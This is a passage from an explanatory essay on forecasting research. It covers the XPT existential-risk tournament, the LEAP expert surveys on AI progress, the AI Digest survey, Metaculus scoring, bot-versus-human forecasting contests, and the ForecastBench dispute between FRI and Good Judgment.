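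Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues had expected superforecasters to predict better than specialists and emerge as the "winners" of tournaments on existential risk, but superforecasters have not done so thus far.

Both groups beat educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two naive benchmarks, "no change" and "the trend continues". FRI points out that the questions suited these benchmarks, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

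Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. For these questions, combining forecasts therefore mattered far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than a forecast that the trend would continue.

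FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and level of concern were all close to zero, so the early results don't favour either side of the debate. They are limited evidence in any case, because skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

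More of the tournament's questions will be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Whether rare disasters can have useful probabilities

A more basic objection is that nobody should rely on numbers like 3% or 0.38%. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is never a clearly correct set of similar events to use. An insurer can tolerate this problem with car accidents, where the choice of set might change its estimate by 20%, but extinction from AI has no past cases to count.

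Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, objects instead that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out how bad the event would be. Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than 10 million people, but one would kill 20 million and the other 2 billion. A forecaster who says 1% is equally right about both, though the expected deaths are 200,000 for the first and 20 million for the second. The XPT partly avoids this problem because its forecasters gave separate probabilities for catastrophe and extinction.

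Taleb would rather have institutions that can survive extreme shocks, or even benefit from them, than try to estimate the chance of each shock. He and Tetlock began a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it, partly because, as Karger and colleagues recall, Tetlock did not think Taleb's approach could replace estimates of probability. Protecting institutions against every extreme risk is very expensive, so a government needs at least a rough guess at how likely each one is to decide which to guard against first.

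Taleb and Tetlock continued the argument in the IJF. In 2022 Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo criticised single-number forecasts of quantities that depend heavily on rare extremes, such as deaths in a pandemic. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered in 2023 that forecasting tournaments and warnings about extreme risks have different purposes and can complement each other. Taleb and other co-authors replied that tournaments are unsuitable for assessing such risks.

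Tetlock is right that setting priorities involves probabilities, even if nobody writes them down, but a tournament may not be able to estimate them well enough to be useful. Karger and colleagues partly concede this in the 2022 plan, where they suggest concentrating on the next five to ten years and revising policies as new forecasts arrive.

### From working paper to journal article

FRI released the tournament's results in 2023 as a 754-page working paper, and the 2025 IJF article is 18 pages long. In 2024, the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

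The Unjournal later asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to compare the two versions of the paper with the evaluators' suggestions. The unverified result, *Deep Analysis*, lists criticisms of the lack of training for participants, the confidence intervals and the method of combining forecasts. The evaluators also asked whether the high dropout rate had biased the results, and whether seeing earlier forecasts had influenced participants' answers.

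The confidence intervals around the medians show how much a group's median might change with a different sample of similar people. They do not show how uncertain each person was, or how far the whole group might be from the truth, so a narrow interval around 0.38% does not mean the risk itself is well known.

By Claude's account, the published article has the same statistical methods but says less about dropout and about how to ask for very small probabilities. It adds a discussion of Delphi, a method in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of each other's answers and then forecast again. In a passage Claude quotes, the article describes the XPT's stages as "heavily inspired by Delphi processes". It also raises the question of whether participants would have changed their minds more readily if they had been anonymous throughout.

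If the XPT took any method from the IJF, Delphi is the best candidate, but the case is weak. The method is decades older than the journal. The article cites a 1999 IJF review of Delphi by Gene Rowe and George Wright, but Claude found no mention of Delphi in the 2023 working paper. The 2022 plan only briefly suggests using Delphi-style methods within teams, and it cites a review from another journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

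The plan cites no IJF article, not even the 2014 formula paper that Tetlock co-wrote. Its account of reciprocal scoring draws on economists' work on games and on rewarding people for predicting their peers. The journal published the tournament's results and may have prompted the researchers to compare it with Delphi, but there is little sign that they used the IJF when they designed the tournament.

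## Expert panels and scored contests on AI, 2025 to 2026

FRI collected the XPT's forecasts in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and they were soon out of date. Its newer survey, LEAP, questions the same panel every month to track how opinions about AI change. Other surveys and contests now ask questions that resolve within months, so organisers can score people, and increasingly AI systems, without waiting until 2030 or 2100.

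### LEAP's panel and forecasts

LEAP began in June 2025 and should run until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. Each monthly round, or wave, has its own theme, and panellists explain their forecasts in writing.

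In the first three waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's median was 10%. The median expert also expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27%, while the public's median was 12%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but tended to expect less progress where they disagreed.

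The experts' professions made little difference. In 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, FRI found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results don't support the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and AI company staff are enthusiastic.

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question about when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the public by 2031 and superforecasters by 2033. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2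 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

AI has exceeded other LEAP forecasts on larger tests. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

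The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously hard math problems, by 2040. If that happens, the 60% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16. The most optimistic quarter of experts, who said at least 81%, will score 0.04 or better, and the least optimistic quarter, who said 30% or less, will score 0.49 or worse. A score on one question is little evidence of anyone's skill, but LEAP will have hundreds of questions.

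### When a share is not a probability

In November 2025, critics noticed that FRI had misreported one of LEAP's main results by announcing that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

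Two panellists can both expect an average of 30% of the panel to choose "rapid", even if one gives rapid progress no chance and the other gives it a 30% chance. The first might be certain that progress will be moderate, but also certain that 30% of the panel will call it rapid, because people disagree about how capable AI is. The second might think there is a 30% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will.

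The second panellist might answer zero instead of 30%, because that person thinks zero is the most likely share and FRI's question did not make clear whether to give the most likely share or the average one.

One LEAP report author at first defended the original wording, arguing that FRI cannot measure objectively which scenario has come true but can survey the panel in 2030 and reward people who predicted the survey's result. The author cited work by Witkowski and colleagues from 2017 and the 2021 paper on reciprocal scoring. The defence has some merit, because the average expected share equals the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But most readers would have taken "a 23% chance" to mean something else, and by early December FRI had rewritten the result as a forecast of the panel's answers.

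The critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall had no slower option to choose. FRI's researcher replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That answers the complaint, but it means the 28% for "slow" combines people who expect steady improvement with people who expect almost none.

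LEAP is connected to the IJF through its people. Tetlock is FRI's chief scientist, and he and Jens Witkowski both co-wrote *Crowd Prediction Systems*. The unusual question comes from research on rewarding forecasts that nobody can check directly, as does reciprocal scoring.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would be a year later. It received 421 responses, mostly from people who found the invitation through its newsletter or on X. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

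The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

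| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
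| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because the errors of earlier and later forecasts cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high.

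The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Even this unusually bullish group did not expect the companies' revenue to grow almost fivefold.

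The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of the dangers its models posed. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the group.

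Epoch AI also compares respondents by a score that ranged from about −6 to 2, but does not give the formula. On forecasts of the next year's AI test scores, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the rest averaged 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance. Expecting such machines soon therefore gave no advantage in these forecasts and did little harm.

Respondents could also add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges should contain it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-Bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Each question had more than a hundred ranges, but they were all checked against the same outcome, so the results amount to seven tests of the group's judgment, one per question.

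Epoch AI credits none of these methods to the IJF. Medians and checks on ranges are common in forecasting, so their similarity to work in the journal does not show that the journal influenced Epoch AI.

### Metaculus's peer score

A raw score is hard to interpret when some questions are much easier than others. Metaculus therefore uses a peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the score is

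100 × (ln p − the average of ln q),

where q stands for each of the other forecasters' probabilities. Suppose someone says 80% and two others say 60% and 70%. If the event happens, the first forecaster beats the others by 0.288 and 0.134 on the log score. The average is 0.211, which makes a peer score of 21. If the event does not happen, the score is −55.

The peer scores on a question add up to zero. In the example, the person who said 70% gets 1 and the person who said 60% gets −22. The score is still proper because forecasters cannot change the part that depends on other people's forecasts, so they do best by maximising their own log score.

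Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, which can make gambling attractive. A guaranteed 10 points is worth 100 when squared, but an even chance of 0 or 20 points is worth 200 on average. Metaculus considers the system essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, since luck then matters less.

Metaculus cites no paper as the origin of the peer score. The score compares forecasters with each other, much as the M-competitions compare methods, but its formula follows naturally from the log score Metaculus already used.

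### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus also runs contests between AI bots and people it calls Pros, chosen for their records on the site and their clear explanations. According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

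Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only questions that the Pros did not answer, so that a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the two teams. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored the bots against the Pros using a version of the peer score. If the event happened, the bots' score was 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability).

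The bots have quickly closed most of their gap with the Pros, from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros won the summer contest by only 0.26 points. That is roughly the difference in score between forecasts of 60% and 59.8% for an event that then happens.

The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93% of the time. The result doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring, the range of statistical uncertainty ran from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for either side. In the summer, individual Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten when Metaculus ranked people and bots together.

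Bots have done at least as well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks the models are close. He also works with Preseen, which makes forecasting bots.

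### Choosing forecasters or adding more

A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the Pros by 12.08 points, far more than the top ten did. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse. Many bots use the same few language models and search services, so they probably share many mistakes that combining their forecasts cannot remove.

The IJF paper closest to this subject is *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which compares the accuracy of markets, polls and elite forecasters using averaged Brier scores. Its data come from 1,300 people and 147 questions over the four years of Good Judgment's tournament, according to the Overcoming Bias post *Elite-Only Financial Markets*.

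Metaculus's bot team resembles Good Judgment's elite teams, because both organisations identified good forecasters on one set of questions and tested them on another. But Metaculus describes its procedure as a simpler version of the one it designed for its own series, and does not credit the IJF paper. People and bots also may not behave alike, since small groups of Metaculus's best human forecasters did not clearly beat the whole crowd. A mediocre human forecaster may have information that the others lack, which is less likely for a mediocre bot running on the same model as a good one.

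### ForecastBench and its superforecasters

FRI's contest for AI systems, ForecastBench, has caused a public argument with Good Judgment. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. FRI compares the systems with 39 superforecasters who answered a set of questions once, in July 2024.

The argument began in February 2026, when FRI published the fifth wave of LEAP. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. In a blog post, FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the post left out the reasons in the full report. Many superforecasters expected an early AI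 win because they thought the test favoured AI. It had many questions about weather, sport and finance, and so many systems entered that one might beat that score by luck.

Good Judgment was right that the summary left out something important, though the dates were correct. A forecaster can without contradiction expect AI to win soon and think the win won't mean much.

AI matched the superforecasters well before any of the median dates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and the others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. FRI added that the evidence fitted parity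 better than a clear AI lead, and that the comparison was becoming less reliable.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied later that month that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which were more accurate in the original Good Judgment experiments. *Not So Fast* also argued that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really data questions.

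Given these objections, FRI's result shows that AI systems have matched the combined answers superforecasters gave individually in 2024, not that they can match a team of superforecasters working today. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but FRI had already acknowledged the problem of the old baseline.

### Questions that already have a price

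For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and a system could do quite well by copying it. FRI had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems did the same.

The superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so FRI adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market says 70%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market.

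*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, applies this test to 527 entries. On the 57 market questions that have answers so far, the superforecasters averaged −0.017 and Cassi's system averaged −0.022. Of the entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be exempt from that correction because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out. Without the correction, both beat the market. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters but weak for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it was doing well on the same leaderboard.

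The figure of 442 also makes the entries look worse than they are. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price participants were given, but the calculation uses the price ten days later, on the day the forecasts were due. That later price is more accurate, and no participant had been given it. On the fairer comparison, with the price participants were given, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than copying that price would have.

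FRI's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw prices, so their results partly reflect the market too. This does not prove that any particular system copies the price, because a good independent forecast will often be close to a good market price.

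Comparing scores on this scale across dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts had not changed. FRI's scale depends on the difficulty of all the market questions, and the newer ones were harder.

Karger, Jacobs and Tetlock co-wrote both the XPT's IJF article and the paper that introduced ForecastBench, though the latter appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. FRI chose the adjusted score after running its own simulations, in which the score's ranking of forecasters had a correlation of 0.91 with their true ranking, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score and 0.64 for an ordinary Brier score. The market price serves as a benchmark, much like the naive forecasts in the M-competitions, but it is much harder to beat than a forecast of "no change".

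FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers. Metaculus's contests come closer to this, since Pros and bots answer the same new questions at about the same time. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that people still led "by a large margin", but the Pros' lead in the spring contest was only 1.25 points. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thought that AI equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers should now study harder kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.
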